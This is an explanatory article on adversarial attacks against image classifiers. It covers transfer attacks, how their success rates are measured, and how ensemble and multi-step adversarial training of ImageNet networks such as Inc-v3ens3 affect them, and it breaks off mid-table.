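# Robust training of image classifiers and its effect on transfer attacks

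## Transfer attacks and how their success is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. An attacker can often cause a wrong label by changing the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change a perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such perturbations by searching for the small change that most increased a network's prediction error. They also found that the same perturbation could make even a second network trained on a different subset of the data misclassify the image.

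That second finding makes transfer attacks possible. The attacker computes the perturbation on one network, the surrogate, and then tries the altered image on another, the target, without changing it further. The attacker cannot inspect the target. Robust training defends against this by changing the training procedure to help a classifier keep giving the right label on altered images. Most of the experiments use labelled images from ImageNet or CIFAR-10. ImageNet holds photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and animal, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images. CIFAR-10 holds much smaller pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes.

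In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute its gradients. Black-box attacks work without access to either. In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker repeatedly submits images to the target and adjusts the perturbation according to the outputs, which may be a full set of class scores or only the winning label. A transfer attack doesn't need these outputs. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) requires that the attacker make no queries to the target while computing the perturbation. Hybrid attacks start from surrogate models and refine the result with queries to the target. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes white-box security as the stronger property and black-box security as the more tractable goal for a deployed model.

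An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label, which is much harder to achieve on a network the attacker has never seen.

### Computing the perturbation

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

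x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, f the classifier and ε the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient rises or falls by exactly ε.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hypothesised that this crude step works because neural networks are close enough to linear for tiny changes to many pixel values to add up. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An image has so many values that this total shift can be large even when ε is tiny.

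The gradient at the original image is only a local guide, however. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value more than ε from its original back to that limit. In practice the attacker also keeps all values within the valid range for an image. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and steps the other way, to lower the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from random points within the budget; the version that starts from the unaltered image is usually called I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM. For a handful of images they ran PGD from 100,000 random points each, and the final losses lay close together, with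 no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also used PGD in training, minimising the loss on the worst perturbation the attack could find.

An attack that works better on the surrogate does not necessarily work better on the target. Tramèr and colleagues noted that iterative attacks cause more errors than single-step attacks on the surrogate but transfer at lower rates. A perturbation refined over many steps can fit peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks lack.

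Several additions to the iterative attack counter this. Momentum carries a running average of past gradients into each step, which steadies the direction of the search. Random resizing and padding, or mixing in a little of another image, changes the input before each gradient computation, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of the picture. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran all of these on 1,000 ImageNet-type images, with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, as the surrogate. Their success rates, in per cent, include the following:

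| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| With momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| With momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 |
| With momentum and image mixing | 100.0 | 79.9 | 32.5 |

Going from one step to ten doubles success on the surrogate but cuts it by about a third on both targets. Adding momentum raises success on the targets above the one-step level. The two input changes raise it much further, but even the best of the five attacks fools the transformer, which has a very different architecture, on only a third of the images.

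### Budgets

The budget limits the size of the perturbation, which papers measure with one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry in the perturbation, so an L∞ budget limits how much each pixel value can change but lets all of them change at once. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An L2 budget limits the overall change, so an attacker can change a few pixel values a lot or many of them slightly.

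Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why L∞ budgets appear as fractions of 255. Three are common:

- 4/255, which Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) adopted in *RobustBlack* from the usual protocol for testing defended ImageNet models.
- 8/255, the choice of Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, who wanted perturbations to stay almost imperceptible.
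- 16/255, which Wang, Ge and colleagues describe as common practice for transfer attacks and which applies to the table above.

The largest of these budgets, 16/255, lets each pixel value change by about 6% of its full range. Some authors omit the denominator and write the budgets as 4, 8 and 16.

The two norms can be converted, at least in one direction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If every one of them moves by the full 16/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 norm of the perturbation is

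(16/255) × √150,528 ≈ 0.0627 × 388 ≈ 24.3

So an L∞ budget of 16/255 permits an L2 change of up to about 24, a budget of 8/255 about 12, and a budget of 4/255 about 6. Li and colleagues paired their L∞ budget of 8/255 with a separate L2 budget of 5, which is little more than 3/255 per value when spread evenly over such an image. Success rates at "L2 = 5" and "L∞ = 16/255" are therefore for attacks of quite different strength. The conversion gives only an upper limit, though. An L2 budget of 24 would also allow an attacker to replace a small patch of the image completely, which no L∞ budget of 16/255 permits.

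### Counting successes

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under attack, and it is meaningful only when the attack and the perturbation budget are specified. Strictly, an image counts as robustly correct if no perturbation within the budget makes the classifier mislabel it. Djilani and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly under this definition is intractable in general, so any real attack gives only an upper bound. The bound from a transfer attack is usually loose because the attacker works without the target's gradients.

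The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. Papers differ in which images they count, and this matters most for robust targets, because robust training often lowers clean accuracy.

Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 test images, one standard target and one robust target. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity, assume that any image a target misclassifies before the attack is still misclassified under attack.

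| | Standard target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 800 | 600 |
| Wrong before the attack | 200 | 400 |
| Right before, wrong after | 400 | 60 |
| Success rate over images right beforehand | 400/800 = 50% | 60/600 = 10% |
| Success rate over all images | 600/1,000 = 60% | 460/1,000 = 46% |

On the first count, the attack is five times as successful against the standard target as against the robust one. On the second, the two targets look fairly similar, because 400 of the 460 "successes" against the robust target are images it misclassified even without the attack. An attack that left every image unchanged would therefore score 40% against the robust target on the second count.

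If a paper gives both clean accuracy A and robust accuracy R on the same images, readers can calculate the attack's success rate over all images as 1 − R, and over initially correct images as 1 − R/A, assuming that wrong answers stay wrong. The two rates can lead to different conclusions about robust training. Awad and colleagues attacked a set of large ImageNet networks at 16/255, using a small standard network, DenseNet121, as the surrogate. Accuracy on the attacked images was almost the same for a standard EfficientNetV2-L (46.85%) and an adversarially trained DenseNet201 (46.60%), which had been trained on attacked images with their correct labels. The rate over all images therefore shows no benefit from robust training. But clean accuracy was 84.35% for the standard network and 64.10% for the adversarially trained one, so the first lost about 44% of its correct answers and the second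 about 27%.

The same floor probably runs through the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, who count every image with a wrong final label. Against their adversarially trained target the plain ten-step attack scored 39.7%, momentum 40.6%, random resizing 41.4% and image mixing 41.8%. Attacks that differ by a factor of two on VGG-16 are all but tied here. Their tables give no clean accuracy for this target, so the size of the floor is a guess, but a network that mislabels well over a third of the unaltered images would produce just this pattern. Their targeted attacks fit the guess. An existing error seldom happens to match the one label the attacker wants, so targeted rates have almost no floor, and all but one of the targeted attacks scored 0.3% or less on the same target. (Targeted attacks also transfer badly in general, so this is weak support.)

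Experimenters have three ways around the problem. The first is to count, for each target, only the images it labels correctly before the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) does this to separate failures caused by the attack from errors the detectors already made. The second is to use only images that every model in the comparison labels correctly. Li and colleagues drew 5,000 such images from ImageNet, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a common set as one of several stricter test rules. A common set puts all targets on equal terms, but it favours easy images, more so as weaker models join the comparison, and it has to be redrawn when a new model gets one of the images wrong. Partly because of this redrawing, Li and colleagues also use the third method, which is to report the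 targets' accuracy instead of a success rate.

Djilani and colleagues instead count an image as a success if the attack changes the label the target assigns, even if the original label was wrong. An attack that does nothing therefore correctly scores zero. But changes from one wrong label to another, or from wrong to right, also count as successes, and the denominator still includes all the images. In the invented example, the attack on the robust target would score 6% plus the share of the 1,000 images that the target had already misclassified and that the attack moved to a different label.

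Preprocessing also affects measured attack success, though much less than the choice of images does. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop an image before labelling it, but many attack papers skip this step. When Li and colleagues included it, the average accuracy of their target classifiers on the same attacked images rose from 86.16% to 87.79%.

### Robust targets, and two kinds of robustness

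Papers on new attacks now routinely include robust targets, for two reasons. First, success against an undefended network may be a poor predictor of success against a defended one. Djilani and colleagues cite the LGV attack, which draws many surrogates from one network by training it further at a high learning rate. Its success rate fell from 87.39% on a standard target to 2.17% on an adversarially trained one. Second, attacks can rank differently against defended networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that an attack that optimises the perturbation over shifted copies of the image did worse than random resizing on all eight standard models. It did better against a defence that averages predictions over noisy copies, and much better against one that first cleans the image with a generative model (32.3% versus 19.9%).

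Two tools from white-box research help choose such targets. AutoAttack is a fixed set of strong attacks, mostly white-box, that needs no tuning for each new model. RobustBench is a public ranking of robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For ImageNet, it uses an L∞ perturbation budget of 4/255.

"Robust" can refer to two different properties, and attack papers often put models of both kinds in the same table. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, which is whether any perturbation of a given image within the budget produces a wrong label. Distribution robustness concerns changes that no attacker chose, such as noise, blur, fog or a drawing in place of a photograph. Experimenters measure it as average accuracy over many images with such changes, which do not depend on the network under test.

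Robustness to adversarial perturbations doesn't imply robustness to corruptions such as fog or noise, or vice versa. Fog can change pixel values by far more than 16/255, so a network that withstands every perturbation within that budget may still fail in fog. A network can also do well on random noise and remain open to attack, because noise almost never points in the most harmful direction. Mądry and colleagues found that the perturbations produced by PGD gave a much higher loss than a random point within the same budget, as did every point on the straight line between two such perturbations. A network made robust by training on stylised or mixed images has only seen changes that weren't chosen to fool it, so its accuracy on such changes doesn't measure how well it would resist an attacker with a good surrogate.

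## Ensemble adversarial training of Inception networks

Many papers on transfer attacks use the same three robust targets: Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens. Tramèr and colleagues trained them on ImageNet in 2017 by ensemble adversarial training, in which one network learns partly from attacked images computed on other networks. Each target is a single network rather than an ensemble that votes. They designed the method to fix an earlier, simpler procedure that had seemed to make an ImageNet network robust but had mostly made the network's own gradient useless to an attacker.

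### One-step adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the network throughout training, so the cost of the attack recurs at every training step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, relied on attacks that need only one gradient. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google, and their preferred attack was a targeted version of FGSM:

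x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y_LL))

Here y_LL is the label that the network rates least likely for the image.

In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with attacked versions, computed on the network in its current state. They then trained on the mixed batch with the correct labels, giving each attacked image a weight of 0.3. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, because a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget. Accuracy at ε = 16, in per cent, came out as follows (the last row is from a slightly earlier stage of training):

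| Test images | Standard Inception v3 | One-step trained |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| One-step attack | 29.5 | 73.9 |
| Iterative attack towards the least likely label | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The network lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy and became almost immune to the one-step attack, but it gained almost no robustness to the iterative one. Kurakin and colleagues also trained with iterative attacks, but they obtained no robustness and could not prevent a significant loss of clean accuracy.

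They still expected some protection against transfer attacks. Between two standard copies of Inception v3, 56% of the successful FGSM images transferred, but only 13% of those from the iterative attack in the table did. An attacker without access to the target therefore seemed limited to one-step attacks, which transfer but which the trained network resists, or iterative attacks, which would defeat the network but seldom transfer. These results did not show that the trained network would resist transferred one-step attacks, however, because the transfer experiment used only standard networks and the trained network had shown resistance only to one-step attacks computed on itself.

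Another odd result came when Kurakin and colleagues trained with plain FGSM, which uses the correct label. Accuracy was higher on attacked images (87.0%) than on unaltered ones (76.6%). They called this label leaking and attributed it to the simple, one-step attack, which makes a predictable change that depends on the correct label, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. They therefore preferred to aim the attack at the least likely label, which does not require the correct one.

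*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) complicates this explanation.

That paper reports label leaking even when the attack never used the correct label, and suggests that over a range of small budgets the one-step direction lowers the loss instead of raising it. If so, this could explain the leaking without the network using a hidden label.

### How training spoils the gradient

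Tramèr and colleagues, whose co-authors included Kurakin and Goodfellow themselves, worked out why this happens. Adversarial training is meant to minimise the loss on the worst perturbation within the budget:

minimise over f: the average of max L(f(x′), y), where x′ ranges over all images within ε of x

One-step training replaces the inner maximum with the loss at a single point, the output of the one-step attack. Training can make this loss low by making the network robust, so that no x′ within the budget has a high loss. It can also do so by making the loss so sharply curved around each training image that the gradient there is a poor guide, and the one-step attack lands on a harmless point while harmful ones remain nearby. Tramèr and colleagues call this second outcome a degenerate minimum. It is possible because the weights being trained determine both how the network responds to an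 attack and how good the attack is. More generally, hiding the useful gradient without removing the harmful perturbations is called gradient masking.

They looked for this in the Inception v3 of Kurakin and colleagues, and several measurements agreed:

- On a standard Inception v3, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. On the one-step trained network, it reached 7%.
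- The average cosine similarity between one-step and iterative perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.
- The average size of the gradient rose, from 0.10 to 0.17. The loss surface had therefore not become flat, which would have been an innocent reason for weak attacks.
- One-step perturbations computed on the trained network were weak even against networks with no defence. They gave a standard Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from a standard Inception v3.

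The last of these results rules out the explanation that the network just memorised what one-step attacks look like. If it had, perturbations computed on it would still have fooled other networks at the usual rate.

A small change to the attack gives the most direct evidence. Tramèr and colleagues first moved the image a short way in a random direction, to leave the curved region around it, and only then computed the gradient:

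x′ = x + α · sign(z), with z drawn at random

x″ = x′ − (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′ L(f(x′), y_LL))

With α = ε/2, the random step uses half the attack's perturbation budget. At a budget of 16/256 (nearly 16/255), the white-box error of the Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks was 26.6% without the random step and 64.8% with it. The network mislabels 22.0% of unaltered images, so the one-step attack without the random step added 4.6 percentage points of error.

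On the adversarially trained network, the randomised attack even beat an attack with two gradient steps, which reached 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attacker more than a first step along the gradient. On a standard Inception v3, the two-step attack was stronger, as usual, reaching 86.3% compared with 80.0% for the randomised attack.

For each of 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations aligned with the gradient would cause an error, up to a limit of 100. At perturbation budgets of 10 and above, they found none for about 80% of the images on the network trained with one-step attacks, and at least 90 for most of the rest. This split suggests that the network's gradient is a poor guide to adversarial perturbations on most images and a good one on the rest, rather than that the network is uniformly more robust.

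Gradient masking does not protect a model against an attacker who uses another model's gradient. One-step perturbations computed on a standard Inception v4 gave the adversarially trained Inception v3 an error rate of 36.3%, ten points higher than perturbations computed with its own gradient. The black-box attack was stronger than the white-box attack, even though a white-box attacker could always use the same perturbation. In any defence, this result is a warning sign of gradient masking.

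Randomising the one-step attack during training still left the network vulnerable to a multi-step attack. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a network trained this way was over 90% accurate against the randomised one-step attack but 18.0% accurate against PGD with 20 steps.

### Attacked images from other networks

Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its perturbations from other networks whose weights are fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken these perturbations, so it can lower its loss on the perturbed images only by classifying them correctly. Because perturbations transfer between networks, those from another network reasonably approximate the worst case.

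The procedure has four steps:

1. Take one or more networks that have already completed standard training, and freeze their weights.
2. For each batch, pick a source of attacks at random, either one of the fixed networks or the network in training.
3. Compute the one-step attack towards the least likely label on that source, and replace half of the images in the batch with their attacked versions.
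4. Update the network in training on the whole batch, with the correct labels.

The three well-known targets differ in their architecture and in the fixed networks that supplied attacks:

| Trained network | Architecture | Fixed networks |
|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet-50 (v2) |
| Inc-v3ens4 | Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet-50 (v2), Inception-ResNet v2 |
| IncRes-v2ens | Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 |

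The final digit in the names Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 is the number of attack sources, including the network being trained. Inc-v3ens3 was therefore the source of about a third of its own training attacks, and Inc-v3ens4 of about a quarter.

The extra networks' weights are fixed, so their perturbations can be computed once for the whole training set, without adding computation to each training step. Tramèr and colleagues instead held all the networks in memory and used smaller batches of 16. The two Inception v3 networks took about 280 passes through the training data, compared with 187 for the one-step version, partly because the batches were smaller and partly because the attacked images were harder.

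### What the theorem promises

Training on attacks from a few known networks helps only if the robustness carries over to unknown ones. Tramèr and colleagues borrowed a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one distribution of data and face another at test time. Let A₁, …, A_k be the distributions of attacked images from the fixed networks, and A* the distribution that a future attacker will produce. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training images, every network f of the given type satisfies

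error on A* ≤ training error on A₁, …, A_k + disc + 2C_N + O(√(ln(1/δ)/N))

"Error" here means average loss. C_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily networks of this type can fit random labels, and it shrinks as N grows. The term specific to attacks is the discrepancy, disc. Two networks h₁ and h₂ give the same label on some share of images under Aᵢ and on some share under A*. The discrepancy is the largest difference between these two shares for any pair of networks, averaged over the k training attacks.

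The bound is useful when the networks that are robust to the training attacks are largely the same ones that are robust to the future attack. The future attack doesn't have to respect an L∞ budget. The proof assumes a bounded loss and, for simplicity, covers a network trained only on images from the fixed sources, with equal numbers from each.

The theorem gives no guarantee against attacks much stronger than those used in training, which were all one-step attacks. It also does not give an error rate for any actual Inception network. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that stronger formal guarantees seemed out of reach for ImageNet, and turned to experiments.

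### Results on ImageNet and MNIST

For the tests, they used three standard networks that had played no part in training: Inception v4, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101. They ran five kinds of attack on each network and on all three together, 20 attacks in total, and recorded the highest error rate from any one attack. The budget was 16/256. The first three columns give the error rates they reported, in per cent, over all images. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives the worst transfer attack's success rate over initially correct images.

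| Network | Clean error | White-box, one step | Worst transfer attack | Correct answers lost to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 | 37 |
| Inception v3, one-step trained | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 | 24 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 | 14 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 | 12 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, standard | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 | 31 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step trained | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 18 |
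| IncRes-v2ens | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 9 |

Ensemble training cut the damage from transfer attacks by roughly two thirds or more relative to the standard networks. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 2.2 points for Inception v3 and by 0.6 points for the larger Inception-ResNet v2. One-step training had reduced the damage from transfer attacks by less, although its white-box results look better.

Adding a third fixed network helped little. Inc-v3ens4 has a transfer error 0.6 points lower than Inc-v3ens3 but a clean error 0.6 points higher. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit comes from separating the attacks from the network being trained, and that variety among the source networks adds little. One pair of networks is weak evidence for this, but the gradient measurements also support it. The one-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss on the two networks,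 compared with 7% after one-step training, which means that much of the masking was gone.

The results on MNIST were more mixed. With one convolutional architecture, the worst transfer error fell from 29.3% after one-step training to 17.2% with one fixed network and 14.5% with three. With a fully connected architecture, it rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one fixed network and fell only to 29.8% with three.

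Ensemble adversarial training did not make the ImageNet networks robust to white-box attacks. Under iterative attacks and the randomised one-step attack, their error rates were similar to those of the one-step trained Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues accepted this, arguing that such attacks matter in a black-box setting only if they transfer, and that plain FGSM transferred best in their tests. Attacking all three held-out networks together was no stronger than attacking them one at a time. The defence therefore depended partly on iterative attacks transferring poorly in 2017.

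### The NIPS 2017 competition

A contest at the machine-learning conference NIPS soon tested the method more widely. Entrants in the attack track submitted programs that altered images within an L∞ limit, without querying the defences. The organisers ran every attack against every defence and scored each defence by its average accuracy.

IncRes-v2ens took part as a baseline and finished first of 70 submissions in the first development round, with a score of 95.3% against 89.9% for the runner-up. These scores are far above the accuracies in the table, partly because the organisers deliberately chose easy images. Without any attack, the network labelled 97.9% of them correctly. The scores are also averages that include any weak attacks the entrants submitted.

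Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, which let later entrants mount white-box attacks on it, but most of the top final defences still built on it. The winning team added a new way to remove the perturbation, now called the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), and scored 95.3%. The second-placed team randomly resized and padded images before passing them to IncRes-v2ens and scored 92.4%.

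The defence that won the final had the highest average accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy randomly perturbed each image before passing it to IncRes-v2ens. It kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack, including those aimed at the released network.

### Stronger transfer attacks

Within two years, this protection had largely disappeared. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) first investigated why defended networks resist transfer by comparing maps of the image regions that matter most to each network's decision. Standard networks had similar maps, while defended networks relied on other regions. A perturbation fitted to one standard network may therefore concentrate on regions that a defended network largely ignores.

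Their remedy was to make the perturbation work on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for each copy would be slow, but a convolutional network responds almost identically to an image shifted by a few pixels. The gradients for the shifted copies are therefore roughly shifted copies of one gradient, and their weighted average is a blur:

Σ wᵢⱼ · (gradient for the image shifted by i, j) ≈ W ∗ ∇ₓ L(f(x), y)

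The grid W holds the weights, and ∗ denotes convolution. Each attack step still needs one gradient, plus a blur over 15 by 15 pixels. The resulting perturbations are visibly smoother than those of FGSM. This smoothness may be part of their advantage, because the defended networks had trained on unblurred one-step perturbations, but that is a guess.

Dong and colleagues combined the blur with random resizing and computed the attack on four standard networks at once. At ε = 16, it succeeded on an average of 82% of images across eight defences: the three ensemble-trained networks and five defences that clean or transform the image. The surrogates included Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2, the same architectures that had supplied attacks during the training of Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens. Unfamiliar surrogates therefore can't fully explain why these two networks failed. The attack was also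 much stronger than the one-step attacks used in training, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

*Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack based on image mixing. With Inception v3 as the only surrogate, the attack on its own fooled a standard Inception v4 on 82.6% of images but Inc-v3ens3 on only 39.0%. Combining it with the blur and random resizing raised these rates to 89.0% and 72.2%.

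In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) mixed the image with versions of itself in random artistic styles and averaged the gradients over 20 such mixtures. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed the attack's starting momentum. It is normally zero, which leaves the direction of the first few steps unsettled. They ran five preliminary steps of ten times the normal size, kept the accumulated momentum, discarded the changes to the image and then began the real attack.

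The table gives attack success rates in per cent at ε = 16. "Four networks" means Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a large ResNet, all with standard training. "Three networks" means the same set without the ResNet.

| Attack | Surrogate | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, from Dong and colleagues | Inception v3 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 7.0 |
| Blur and resizing (2019) | Inception v3 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 37.4 |
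| Admix with blur and resizing (2021) | Inception v3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 52.4 |
| Style transfer (2023) | Inception v3 | 68.3 | 68.1 | 46.3 |
| FGSM, from Dong and colleagues | Four networks | 27.5 | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Blur and resizing (2019) | Four networks | 84.8 | 82.7 | 78.0 |
| Admix with blur and resizing (2021) | Four networks | 93.9 | 92.3 | 90.0 |
| Momentum initialisation with input changes (2022) | Four networks | 98.0 | 97.2 | 95.0 |
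| Style transfer (2023) | Three networks | 89.4 | 89.1 | 82.6 |

Momentum initialisation explains only part of the success rates in its row. The same attack without the preliminary steps, but with momentum, resizing, blurring and rescaling, reached 91.3%, 90.1% and 86.6%. Without the input changes, the preliminary steps made almost no difference on these targets. With Inception v3 as the only surrogate, success on Inc-v3ens3 went from 14.5% to 14.3% when they were added. The gains came mainly from varying the inputs and using several surrogates. Tramèr and colleagues had seen no benefit from several surrogates, but their attacks lacked momentum and input changes.

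Small differences between rows from separate papers mean little. Both *Admix* and the style-transfer paper report results for plain Admix against Inc-v3ens3 with the same budget and number of steps. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the results are close, at 39.0% and 40.9%. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, *Admix* reports 51.0% and the style-transfer paper 26.4%. The two papers used different sets of 1,000 images, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, since the Inception v3 results agree closely. It seems more likely that the teams used different ResNet-101 models or prepared their input differently.

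### Why attack papers kept these targets

By 2022 a success rate above 90% on these networks was no longer remarkable, but new papers still used them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) still listed ensemble adversarial training among the state-of-the-art defences they attacked in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method*.

Convenience probably explains much of this. The weights were public, and the competition had provided 1,000 images with correct labels and target labels. Dong and colleagues used those images with a budget of 16 and ten steps, and later authors kept both settings so that their figures would be comparable. Wang, He and colleagues and Wang, Chen and colleagues both state that they follow the settings of earlier attack papers. The networks were also clearly harder to fool than standard networks when an attack used a single surrogate,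 which left room for a new attack to show an improvement.

Repeatedly testing on these networks made attacks look more general than they were, because several of the "advanced defences" in these papers are the same networks with an image-processing step added. Of the nine defences that Wang, He and colleagues tested, four cleaned or compressed the image and then passed it to Inc-v3ens3, and a fifth was the competition entry built on IncRes-v2ens. High success rates against all of them therefore partly reflect repeated tests of the same networks.

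Wang, Chen and colleagues' attack, which used four surrogates and momentum initialisation, was much less successful against networks with other kinds of adversarial training. It scored 98.0% on Inc-v3ens3, but 28.6% on an adversarially trained ResNet-101 and 21.8% on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a transformer. Some of the successes on these two networks may be images that they mislabelled anyway. PubDef, a later defence, trained on attacks from other networks, as ensemble adversarial training does, but used a much wider choice of attacks.

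The field may be moving away from the ensemble-trained networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of more than 100 attacks leaves out all three. Its five defences are an adversarially trained network, the HGD denoiser from the 2017 competition, and three methods that add noise to the image or clean it. One benchmark doesn't show which targets individual attack papers now use, and some may well keep the old ones for comparison. But its results suggest why those papers should not rely on the old targets. Against HGD, the plain ten-step attack had a success rate of 5.9%, and the strongest input-transformation attack had one of 98.1%. Against the adversarially trained network, the rates were 39.7%, much of which is probably ordinary error, and 60.9%.

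## Multi-step adversarial training, from ResNet-50 to the largest networks

Also in 2017, Mądry and colleagues found another way to avoid the misleading gradients of one-step training. They still computed the attack on the network being trained, but used several gradient steps. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, note that most of the networks that best resist white-box attacks were trained this way. Multi-step training also protects very well against transfer attacks from standard surrogates, but it takes several times as much computing and lowers clean accuracy considerably.

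### The min-max objective

With θ for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation, the objective that one-step training only approximates is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

For an L2 budget, only the norm changes.

If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted label, whether the attacker computes the perturbation from the network's own gradient or transfers it from a surrogate. In practice the guarantee is weaker, because training lowers the loss only on the training images and PGD finds only an approximate maximum.

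The trainer also needs to know how to change the weights, and the worst perturbation itself shifts whenever they change. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, removes this complication. If δ* is the single worst perturbation for the current weights, then

∇_θ [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ] = ∇_θ L(f_θ(x + δ*), y)

δ* is a constant on the right-hand side, so the trainer can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step on the perturbed image. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither holds for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues argued that the points where the loss is not smooth are too rare to matter, and that a local maximum still gives a useful direction for lowering the loss at that point. Their main evidence was that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

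### One training step and its cost

For each batch of images, the trainer does the following:

1. Move every image to a random point within its budget.
2. Run K steps of PGD from there, with the weights fixed, to raise the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with their correct labels.
4. Change the weights to lower that loss.

Kurakin, Tramèr and their colleagues had filled half of each batch with unaltered images. Here the network trains only on attacked images, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. One random start per image is enough, because each image gets a new one the next time it is used.

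Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. Training with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much compute as standard training, which is four times as much for K = 3 and eight times for K = 7. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, use the same arithmetic when they treat 50 epochs with two-step attacks as equivalent to 75 epochs with one-step attacks.

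Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. They trained a ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide, and measured these accuracies, in per cent:

| Network and training | Unaltered images | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, standard | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Narrow, trained on FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
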